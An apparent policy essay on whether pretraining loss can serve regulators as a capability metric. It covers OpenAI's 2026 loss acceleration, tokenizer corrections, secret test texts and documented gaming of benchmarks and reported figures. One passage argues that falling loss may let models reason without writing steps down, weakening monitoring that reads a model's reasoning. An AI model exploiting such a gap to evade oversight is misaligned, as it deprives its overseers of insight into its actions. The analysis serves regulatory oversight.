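L is a model's loss and t is its release date. The height a, the slopes b₁ and b₂ (0.022 and 0.156 a year) and the breakpoint t₀ (February 2026) come from the fit. At the later rate, OpenAI's loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate. The sevenfold ratio between the two rates is uncertain because there are so few models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

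METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit. That seems sensible, because the original chart dates models by release or evaluation, according to the caption in Raschka. A company may finish a base model months before customers see the product, so an unreleased model enters the chart sooner after it is built than the others do.

The slope of 0.022 also averages two very different periods. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, and then hardly changed for almost three years. A pace of 0.156 a year is far faster than the pace during those three years, but perhaps only twice as fast as the earlier progress. Which comparison is fairer depends on why progress stalled and why it resumed.

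AI itself may be one cause of the acceleration. OpenAI's models now write code and help with experiments, and Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. If such help already matters, we would expect loss to fall faster. This explanation would also be the most worrying, because better models would then speed up work on their successors.

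gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, offers a less dramatic account. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, which gw treats as common knowledge in the field. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a base model nicknamed "Spud", from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months after that, long enough for another large run, which outsiders usually estimate to take three or four months. On this account, OpenAI repaired its pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human research in one go, and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't insist that this is right but regards it as the default explanation, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

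Other evidence supports the first half of that account. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4, as companies focused on reinforcement learning. The exception was GPT-4.5, which used about ten times more pretraining, but OpenAI soon retired it.

Anthropic's figures make it harder to attribute all of the speed-up to repairs at OpenAI. The company published its own series in December 2026, and 机器之心 lists the values. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, a fall of about 0.05 a year. Three models in three months are weak evidence of a trend, but Anthropic seems to have sped up in the same year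 as OpenAI, though by less, and a backlog of repairs at OpenAI would not explain that.

The timing also doesn't prove that AI was responsible. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running series that began in 2024, looked at each company's capability index separately. OpenAI's score began to climb about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Commentators attributed the later acceleration to coding agents, but nobody explained the earlier one that way, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist suspects that both came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic took up later. That argument concerns the index and can't explain a fall in pretraining loss, but it is a reason not to credit AI agents with every acceleration that happens after they become useful.

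If OpenAI was working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, whereas the pace should hold or increase if AI is speeding up the research. A regulator that also knew how much computation went into each base model would not have to wait to find out. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computation in place of dates, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods. The regulator could then ask whether people or AI had found the better methods.

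A change of tokenizer is a less likely cause, because it would tend to raise the average error per token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI moved to o200k, which has a larger vocabulary, with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text with fewer tokens. Suppose a model's errors on a file add up to 910 over 1,000 tokens, for an average of 0.91. If the new tokenizer divides the file into 950 tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the total stays the same but the average rises to 0.958. An uncorrected switch would therefore have hidden some progress during the apparent standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer change couldn't have caused the 2026 drop unless OpenAI switched again that year.

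The small amount of test text is a more serious problem. Some of the luck in the choice of files cancels out, because every model was tested on the same files, and an easy file is easy for all of them. But newer models could have an advantage on these files. Fragments of the code might have leaked into later training data, or earlier OpenAI models might have written some of it in a style that later models can easily predict.

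The AI company Magic guards against such problems in its own tests. According to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, Magic measures loss on its own code, private code acquired from other startups, recent research papers with few citations, and worked solutions to private mathematics problems. It removes any document that shares a 96-character stretch of text with the training data. It also extracts text from test documents with different software than it uses for training data, because models can learn the software's quirks. If OpenAI's loss curve also bent in February 2026 on code written outside OpenAI and on ordinary prose, regulators would have little reason left to suspect the test set.

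The acceleration is probably real, but its cause is unsettled until someone runs that check. The published numbers fit both gw's account and the AI explanation. They justify questions from a regulator, but they are a poor basis for concluding that AI systems at OpenAI have begun to do AI research on their own.

### From loss to test scores

Even when everyone trusts a loss figure, it is hard to predict a model's test scores from it. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined the reason in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests.

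They followed the calculation that turns a model's predictions into a score. It starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which is close to an ordinary loss and improves quite regularly with scale. The evaluator converts this to a plain probability, then compares it with the probabilities of the wrong answers on offer:

share of correct answer = p(correct) / Σ p(each answer offered)

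Finally, the evaluator marks the question right if the correct answer has the largest share. Each of these steps weakened the relation between score and scale.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast mostly because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. For example, on a question with four choices, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. It gets the question right because the correct answer has the highest probability. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.3, but it has also learned a common misconception, so it gives one wrong answer 0.35 and the others 0.03 and 0.02. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, at 1.20 instead of 1.61, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale.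 Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible, since the probabilities of right and wrong answers change together in ways that researchers can study.

This helps explain why Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts for school science were off by more than ten points. Loss on held-out text is even less directly related to the score, because the text contains neither the questions nor their wrong answers. Most of the abilities that worry regulators also aren't multiple-choice tasks. To break into a network, for example, a model has to get a long series of actions right, and a single mistake can undo everything before it.

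These findings are compatible with those of Du and colleagues, who measured scores and losses on checkpoints they had already trained and found that loss orders models from one family well. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why a developer has trouble predicting the next model's score before training it.

### Similar losses, different capabilities

The clearest evidence against using loss alone comes from finished products. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their scores on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic builds partly from private tests. The table's values come from 机器之心. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese article on the same publication, gives the same figures for the 2024 and 2025 models, apart from rounding. Each company measures loss on its own code, so a GPT model's loss can't be compared with a Claude model's.

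| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
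| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased Claude model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The first four rows come close to a controlled comparison. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower and a score 10 points higher. This supports using loss as a measure of capability when models have had roughly the same kind of post-training. The reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost exactly the same loss as GPT-4o but score 15.5 and 22 points higher, respectively. Reinforcement learning therefore raised the index score by more than GPT-4.5's tenfold increase in pretraining did. A rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher.

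Kaplan works for a competitor that prefers a different way of pacing development, and the index is Anthropic's own, so a regulator might want to compare it with the public index. Epoch AI puts o1 at about 142.7 and o3 at about 147.1, which is a smaller gap but the same order. It also finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, against 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Epoch AI reports a similar, though smaller, acceleration in METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete, which began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat throughout. Reasoning models improved most at mathematics and programming, which feature heavily in these tests, so the indices may exaggerate the general gain, but it seems unlikely that the gain is only a product of the tests.

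Anthropic's three Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, show the same pattern at a second company. Their losses were identical to three decimal places, but the last model scored 10.5 points higher than the first.

Loss tracks capability better among the Claude models of 2026. Across the seven in the table, the correlation between loss and AECI is about −0.95. Some of that is expected, because Anthropic was improving its pretraining and its post-training over the same months, and any two things that improve together will correlate. But the unreleased model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and a slightly lower AECI score. It also has practically the same loss as Fable 5.2 and scores 3.6 points less, perhaps because its post-training was less complete. A regulator that knew only the loss could have misjudged a model's score by several points in either direction.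 For comparison, the whole advance from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was less than 5 points.

Microsoft AI's charts of reinforcement learning on MAI-Thinking-1 show how much a single base model can improve. Scores on competition mathematics, programming problems and repairs to real software rose over many thousands of steps, by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps grew by a given factor. The pretraining loss was fixed before reinforcement learning began, so it was the same for the weak model at the start and the strong one at the end.

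Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR research note in which Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and a colleague offer another possible explanation for why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while two capability indices did not. They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A reasoning model can write out intermediate steps, check them and start again, which raises its test scores. Pretraining loss doesn't measure that skill, because it scores one immediate prediction at a time. METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports, and the explanation remains a hypothesis.

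If it is right, loss measures how much a model can do without writing anything down, which is narrower than capability. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, which supports this interpretation. This ability matters for safety because developers often monitor a model by reading its reasoning. A regulator could take a low loss as a sign that such monitoring is becoming less reliable, even when the model's overall score has hardly changed.

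### The unknown floor

Another difficulty is that nobody knows how low the loss on a given text can go. If L is the loss and E is the scaling law's floor, a better model can remove only the difference, L − E, which is called the reducible loss. A regulator sees only L, so it can't tell whether a given fall in L is a small step towards the floor or most of the remaining distance.

GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model differ by 0.029. The next table shows what that difference would mean under three invented floors. The last column shows how many times more computation the older method would have needed, using the formula for effective compute with a scaling exponent of 0.10.

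| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, GPT-6.2 Astra | Reducible loss, unreleased model | Share removed | Equivalent computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.461 | 0.432 | 6% | 1.9 times |
| 0.60 | 0.161 | 0.132 | 18% | 7.3 times |
| 0.70 | 0.061 | 0.032 | 48% | about 630 times |

The floor must be below 0.732, since a model has already reached that value. The figure of 630 is hardly credible as the gap between two models from the same company, so a floor as high as 0.70 seems unlikely with this exponent. But a real fit would change the exponent along with the floor, and many combinations of the two can match a developer's small models almost equally well and still give different floors. The floor also depends on the test. A model given a whole project will predict a function's name better than one given a single file, because the name may appear in another file.

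The floor affects the interpretation of the acceleration too. If effective compute grows at a rate g a year, the scaling law implies that loss falls at this speed:

speed of fall = α · g · (L − E)

As L approaches E, the same growth in effective compute produces a smaller and smaller fall in loss. Yet OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026, from a lower starting point. If loss was typically 0.90 in the years before the break and 0.80 in the months after it, and α stayed the same, then g must have risen by a factor of about 8 if the floor E is zero, about 9 if it is 0.50, and about 14 if it is 0.70. METR's factor of seven could therefore understate how much the underlying progress sped up.

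A small fall in average loss can also reflect a large improvement on the few tokens that are hard to predict. Even a weak model predicts most tokens in a program well, such as closing brackets and names that appeared a line earlier. Suppose only ten tokens in every thousand depend on understanding the algorithm, and a better model reduces the loss on each from 3 to 1. The average falls by just 0.02, about as much as OpenAI gained in a typical year before the break. A model could achieve the same fall by learning the company's rules for naming and indentation, which would not interest a regulator. To tell the difference, the regulator would need the loss broken down by kind of token or file.

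### Inferences from a reported loss

If a developer reports a loss of 0.73 for its new base model and 0.76 for its previous one, measured on the same text with the same tokenizer, a regulator can reasonably conclude that the new base model is stronger. The regulator can also expect the finished model to outperform its predecessor, provided the post-training is at least as good. With a longer series of losses from the same developer, the regulator can see whether progress has sped up and ask why. The evidence for these uses is strong enough to justify collecting the metric.

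The regulator could not judge from the loss how capable the finished system is, because post-training has moved models by 10 to 20 index points with no change in loss. The loss is even weaker evidence of a specific danger. If one token in a thousand of the test text concerned virology, cutting a model's loss on those tokens from 2 to 1 would lower its average loss by only 0.001, too little for anyone to notice. OpenAI's code presumably contains even less virology. A developer that removed dangerous biology from its training data would also probably see no change in its loss on code, although the model had become safer.

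Reporting loss separately for each subject would help somewhat. Magic, for example, tests its model's knowledge of particular fields to find gaps in its training data. But a low loss on virology papers would show only that a model predicts such papers well. To learn whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, the regulator would have to test the finished model on tasks that resemble that work.

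## Making the numbers comparable between developers

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the heights. Anthropic's published loss for Claude 1, a model from March 2023, is 0.313, while OpenAI's figure for the strongest model it had not released by November 2026 is 0.732. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the older model predicts text far better, which is absurd. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan warned readers about this.

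To rank developers or hold them all to one limit, a regulator needs to compare their absolute loss values. Simple arithmetic can correct for differences in how developers divide text into tokens, but not for differences in the test text or the training data.

### From loss per token to bits per byte

*The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, published by the coding company Playcode in July 2026, compares how the tokenizers of several leading models split the same 2,888-character file of TypeScript code. The GPT-5 models' tokenizer produced 681 tokens, while Claude's newest one produced 1,178. The gap was smaller for English prose, where Claude's tokenizer produced about 1.4 times as many tokens.

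Short tokens are easier to predict than long ones. After "inter" in a sentence about central banks, for example, a model will give "est" a probability close to 1. A tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens therefore gives a lower loss per token for equally good prediction, as with OpenAI's own switch of tokenizer.

The remedy is to divide by something that no tokenizer can change, such as the size of the file in bytes. One byte stores one character of ordinary English or code. Loss times the number of tokens gives the total error, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) turns that total into bits, the unit Greene used to measure compression:

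bits per byte = (loss · tokens) / (ln 2 · bytes) = loss / (ln 2 · bytes per token)

In an invented example, developer A reports a loss of 0.80 with 4.0 bytes per token, and developer B reports 0.70 with 3.2 bytes per token. A's model is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token, because its result is 0.80 / (0.693 · 4.0) = 0.289 bits per byte and B's is 0.70 / (0.693 · 3.2) = 0.316. A file of a million bytes is 250,000 tokens for A's model and 312,500 for B's, so B's smaller loss per token still adds up to a larger total, about 316,000 bits compared with 289,000.

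### The objection to a per-token limit

On the day Pachocki proposed common limits, Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Anthropic's models would therefore look much closer to any fixed threshold for loss per token, and a limit that didn't adjust for this difference would stop Anthropic first.

Playcode's counts show how large the effect could be. The last column below gives the loss per token that a model would have with each tokenizer if it predicted the file at 0.25 bits per byte, assuming one byte per character.

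| Tokenizer | Tokens in the file | Bytes per token | Loss per token at 0.25 bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 models | 681 | 4.24 | 0.735 |
| Grok 4.5 | 718 | 4.02 | 0.697 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 788 | 3.66 | 0.635 |
| Claude, previous | 898 | 3.22 | 0.557 |
| Claude, newest | 1,178 | 2.45 | 0.425 |

All five rows describe equally good prediction. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, the upper end of the range where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities, the model in the first row could continue and the other four would have to stop.

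Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, all at OpenAI, quickly replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens was not hard. Davidmanheim accepted that Pachocki's wording left room for an adjustment, but thought a good-faith attempt at a common rule should not leave competitors to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair.

The OpenAI staff are right about the arithmetic, provided someone counts the tokens and bytes in the actual test text. The conversion between tokenizers depends on the text. A loss of 0.70 with OpenAI's tokenizer corresponds to about 0.40 with Claude's newest one on the TypeScript file, but to about 0.50 on English prose. A rule written in bits per byte avoids this problem and would also cover models without a conventional tokenizer, such as those in Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I* (October 2026), which learn directly from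 raw bytes.

### What the correction does not fix

The published figures still differ widely after the correction. If both companies' code divides into tokens as the TypeScript file does, and Anthropic's figures are per token, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 becomes 0.26 bits per byte and Claude Fable 5.2's 0.237 becomes 0.14, so Claude seems to need about half as many bits. Yet the two models are only three points apart on Anthropic's capability index, and that comparison may favour Claude, because 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from differences between the test texts. Anthropic's code may be more repetitive than OpenAI's.

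A model's perplexity can depend heavily on the text used to test it. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another, though their subject matter overlapped. The second figure is worse than the perplexity of about 50,000 the model would have had if it had guessed evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary. The researchers point out that such collections can differ in how their compilers processed the files, even when the original text is of much the same kind.

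Magnusson and colleagues also consider bits per byte only a partial correction for differences in vocabulary. A model can usually produce the same word in several ways, for example as one token or as two, but the standard calculation counts only the probability of the split that the tokenizer produces. The resulting error is probably small for a well-trained model. Magnusson and colleagues prefer to give every model the same vocabulary, which they could do because they trained their own small models. This is impractical for a regulator, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have to retrain their models.

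The test procedure must also match. If one developer feeds in whole documents and another cuts them into short pieces, the second will report a higher loss, because its model starts each piece with no context. The models must also be at the same stage of training. Developers usually reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) towards the end of a run, which makes loss fall noticeably. Magnusson and colleagues therefore advise comparing unfinished models only when they have completed the same share of their training. A finished model would look misleadingly strong beside another company's model that was two thirds of the way through.

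Differences in training data are the hardest to remove, because a model best predicts the kinds of text it has seen most. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined model designs and public training datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Patel and Han considered it obvious that loss on one fixed text could not rank models trained on different data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead and accepted noisier results. At the small scale they tested, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If that also holds between companies, a good part of one developer's lead over another could come from the same differences in data that make their losses hard to compare.

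Some evidence from larger models is more encouraging. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), measured the losses of the base models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. After correction for differences in tokenizers, these losses and the finished models' release dates together explained 90% of the variation in the finished models' scores on the public capability index. Losses on web pages, code and miscellaneous text correlated strongly with one another, and using one rather than another hardly changed the main result. Ivanov takes this as a reply to Ord's complaint that a test on code flatters recent models because developers now train more heavily on code.

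I would not treat these two results as contradictory.

Patel and Han compared very different datasets, from about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to in 2019 to filtered scrapes of the whole web in 2025. Large developers now train on much of the same material, so their training data should differ less than those datasets did. But in Ivanov's fit, a model released a year later than another with the same loss scored about 7 points higher, presumably because post-training had improved.

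### A secret common text

The most direct remedy is to test every developer's base model on the same text. A third party, such as a government institute or an audit firm, could hold that text and keep it secret.

Running a model on the text would take little computing power compared with training it. Paloma, one of the larger collections built for this purpose, has about 124 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the 30 trillion on which Microsoft AI trained its model. The difficulty is access, because the text and the model have to be on the same computer. Either the developer gives the third party its model, which is among its most valuable secrets, or the third party sends its text to the developer's data centre, where a copy may remain in a log file.

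Even a small leak of the test text can distort the result. A model predicts a memorised passage almost perfectly, so it adds almost nothing to the loss. At a loss of 0.76, memorising 3% of the test text would lower the result by about 0.023, as much as OpenAI improved in a typical year before 2026. An accidental leak could therefore make a developer's model appear to have reached a limit when it had not.

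Developers can search their training data for leaked passages. Magnusson and colleagues did this with a Bloom filter, a compact table of fingerprints that shows whether a paragraph probably appears in the test without storing the paragraph. They removed every training document that contained a match. The holder of a secret text could give developers such a table without handing over the text. But Magnusson and colleagues didn't apply the filter to code, which both OpenAI and Anthropic test on, because code consists mostly of short lines that recur in many programs.

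The holder could also split the text at random, use one half and store the other. If later models improved much more on the used half than on the stored half, the used half would have leaked. Each check exposes some of the stored text, so the holder would have to keep adding to it.

### Freshly written text

Ivanov used only material that appeared after the knowledge cutoffs of all 19 models, so none of them could have memorised it. This protection is temporary because the next generation of models may train on the same pages.

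A regulator would need new text for each round, and the new text might be easier or harder than the old. To keep results comparable between rounds, developers would have to store their older base models and run them on each new text. If last year's model scores 0.30 bits per byte on the old text and 0.32 on the new one, the new text is harder by roughly 0.02 bits per byte.

Scraping new text from the web is cheap, but it raises copyright problems. Ivanov therefore published the experiment's code without the scraped data, and warns that anyone who repeats the scraping may not get identical text. Commissioning new writing avoids these problems. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would cost $150,000 at an assumed 20 cents a word. That is much less than a large training run costs, though specialists in chemistry or software would charge more.

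Fresh text can also favour one developer if AI helped to write it, since models may be better at predicting their own family's style. If half the programmers who supplied the test code used Claude, Anthropic's models would have an advantage. Paying people to write without AI helps only if they comply.

### Many domains at once

A test on one kind of text favours whichever developer trained most heavily on it. Paloma reduces this bias by testing models on 546 domains from 16 sources, including 100 Reddit communities, 100 programming languages, and academic papers sorted by field. The target is at least 100,000 tokens per domain, because small samples give unstable results.

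Results for each domain reveal weaknesses that an average would hide. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models of a billion parameters each, identical except for their training data. The models trained only on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did unusually badly in some domains, and training them for longer did not reliably help. They also found that a small number of very common strings accounts for most of the loss, so the overall loss is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare technical terms.

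Paloma itself would be a poor regulatory test, because anyone can download it and train on it, and it covers only English and code. A regulator could copy its structure with private text, but would then have to decide how much each domain counts. Suppose developer A scores 0.25 bits per byte on code and 0.65 on prose, while B scores 0.30 and 0.58. With equal weights, B is ahead, 0.440 to 0.450. If code counts for two thirds, A is ahead, 0.383 to 0.393. Developers would lobby for the weights that suited them. Ivanov's strong correlations suggest that the choice may matter little between models whose scores are far apart, but a limit matters most to developers whose scores are close. Publishing a result for each domain avoids the argument over weights, but leaves no single number on which to base a limit.

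### Comparing rates of change

Regulators could let each developer keep its own test and compare how fast the losses fall. This is the easiest option because it requires no common text and no access to anyone's model.

The slopes themselves are not comparable, however. A fall of 0.05 per token is worth 0.017 bits per byte at OpenAI's 4.24 bytes per token and 0.029 at Claude's 2.45. What a regulator can compare is each developer's current slope divided by its own earlier slope. If one test's losses are related to another's by

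L₂ = k · L₁ + m

then k multiplies both slopes and cancels in the ratio, while m disappears because it is the same at every date. OpenAI's ratio, as Cotra and Denain calculated it, is about seven. The same calculation for Anthropic gives roughly three, though its recent slope rests on only three models.

The straight-line relation is an assumption, and it will fail if one text is much closer to its floor than the other. Changing the tokenizer partway through a series also distorts the ratio. Claude's newest tokenizer produces 31% more tokens than its predecessor on Playcode's file, so switching would cut the loss per token by about 24% with no improvement in prediction. 机器之心 lists no fall nearly that large between neighbouring Claude models, which suggests that Anthropic corrected for the switch or uses a unit that the switch doesn't affect. A regulator should ask Anthropic which of these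 it did.

Even an accurate ratio doesn't show which developer is ahead. A weak developer that is catching up can have a steeper curve than the leader, and a developer that has always improved quickly will have a ratio near one. Regulators can use ratios to notice that research has sped up across the industry, but not to set one limit for all developers.

### When one developer's series is enough

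Many regulatory uses don't require comparing companies. To track one developer's pace from model to model, a regulator needs only a fixed test for that developer. Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish its models' losses, ideally in comparable form. But he thinks the figures don't have to be comparable at first, because how losses change within one family of models matters most.

A fixed test costs little to run, but the developer has to keep the text, document length and procedure the same, and report bytes per token with every loss. If it must replace the text because the old one has leaked or no longer resembles the code its engineers write, it should first measure several models on both texts. An auditor who later repeats the measurement will need records of all this.

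## Comparing how public benchmarks and internal metrics can be gamed

Good records protect a regulator against honest confusion, but they help much less against a developer that wants a particular result. Gaming a metric means changing the reported number without the change in capability it is supposed to reflect. Researchers have documented considerable gaming of public benchmarks, along with accidents that have the same effect. There is no comparable record for internal metrics, mainly because outsiders have rarely seen them, so the lack of known cases is not evidence that developers don't game them.

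### Leaked answers and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real problem that someone reported to the project, and the model has to write a fix that passes a set of automated tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, and developers came to quote their scores whenever they launched a model.

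In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised developers to stop using the benchmark. One reason was that models had seen tasks and solutions during training, which OpenAI compares to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. Moen (2026), in *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed*, reports that the evidence covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developers did not need to cheat for their models to see the tasks. The projects and their fixes are on the public web, so a developer that trains on public code will collect them unless it carefully filters them out.

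The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct fixes. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model with no advance knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Near that limit, a model that remembers what the faulty tests expect has an advantage over one that only writes good code.

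OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. A regulator that had written the first test into a rule and then followed OpenAI's advice would have needed a third within five months. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to have an audit trail with leak checks, audit results, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

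### Reporting only the best result

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model. Because visitors keep asking new questions, a developer can't simply memorise the answers. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

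Publishing only the highest score exaggerates a model's strength even if all the versions are equally good, because luck affects every score. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering the same model twice under different names, without telling the site. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models or versions ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger model that had both done well on their internal tests. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

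The intervals around the two identical copies' scores were about 20 points either way, which suggests a random error of roughly 10 points. With that error, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that has an interest in the result because it competes on the site, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment with identical copies is still hard to dismiss, because no difference in quality could explain the gap between their scores.

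Private testing also gives a developer more requests from Arena's visitors to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's further training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. They recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company may test at once. A regulator that collects losses could apply the first rule almost unchanged by asking for the loss of every large base model the developer trained in a given period, so that the developer could not choose which one to show.

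### Training data that resembles the test

A developer can also raise a score through its choice of training data, without setting out to train on the questions. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely the vocabulary of a training collection matches that of a test:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w)

Q(w) is the word w's share of the words in the test, P(w) is its share of the training data, and the sum runs over all the words in the test. UCE, or unigram cross-entropy, is measured in bits. It is low when the words that are common in the test are also common in the training data. The formula ignores word order, so UCE can't be used to tell whether a question has leaked.

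The team trained models of up to 3.4 billion parameters on four public collections of text. On all ten benchmarks, collections whose vocabulary was closer to the benchmark's produced higher scores. The collections also differ in quality and style, so this result alone proves little. The team therefore took a single collection and ranked its documents by how much each helped match the vocabulary of seven chosen tests. It then trained separate models on the top 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of documents, using the same amount of text each time.

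Scores on the seven chosen tests rose at every step, by about 14 percentage points per bit of UCE, while scores on four other tests showed no such trend. Selecting data this way is very close to pure gaming, although Kim and colleagues did it as an experiment and do not recommend it for training models. The models were small and the tests fairly simple, so the effect on a leading model may be quite different. But a search for leaked questions is a poor safeguard against this kind of selection, because it checks for copied passages, not similar vocabulary.

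Pretraining loss has the same weakness. A developer that knew a regulator would test on chemistry papers could include more or fewer of them in its training data, depending on which result it wanted.

### One number for two audiences

Developers have an incentive to look strong on public benchmarks but weak to a regulator that can delay them. Banks have acted on a similar incentive by understating the risk figures that determine how much capital they must hold. METR found that one of Anthropic's risk reports understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, though this may not have been deliberate.

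A regulator might hope to offset the two pressures by requiring the developer to report the same number to everyone. If a company told investors that its new base model had a loss of 0.69 and told the regulator 0.72, anyone who saw both figures would know that at least one was wrong. With a single public figure, understating the model's capability would make the developer seem to be falling behind its rivals, and overstating it would bring the regulator in sooner.

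This works fairly well when the loss is far from any limit but badly when it is close, because investors react in proportion to the change in loss, while a limit takes full effect as soon as it is crossed. If the limit is 0.70 and the true loss is 0.695, the developer can escape the limit by reporting 0.705. Investors are unlikely to care about a difference of 0.01, which is about a third of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's next model. A regulator might notice a suspicious number of reported losses just above 0.70, but this would take a long time because a leading developer trains only a few large base models a year.

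The balance also changes with the company's circumstances. A developer about to sell shares wants to look strong, and one about to start a large training run near a limit wants to look weak. OpenAI published its losses when no limit applied to them, so it had more reason to show rapid progress than to hide it. Even if those figures are entirely accurate, a regulator can learn little from them about how the company would report under a limit.

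### When understating pays

A simple model shows what a regulator would need to do to deter a false report. Understating pays when

G > p · F + K

G is what the developer gains by avoiding a delay, p is the chance that the regulator detects the false figure, F is the penalty, and K is the internal cost of keeping a second set of figures. Suppose that avoiding a delay is worth 300 million dollars, the second set of figures costs 20 million, and the penalty is 1 billion. The developer breaks even when

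p = (G − K) / F = (300 − 20) / 1,000 = 0.28

If the developer thinks its chance of being found out is above 28%, it does better by reporting the truth. The figures are invented, but they show which changes matter most.

| Change to the example | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Avoided delay worth 900 million dollars | 88% |
| Internal cost of 150 million dollars | 15% |
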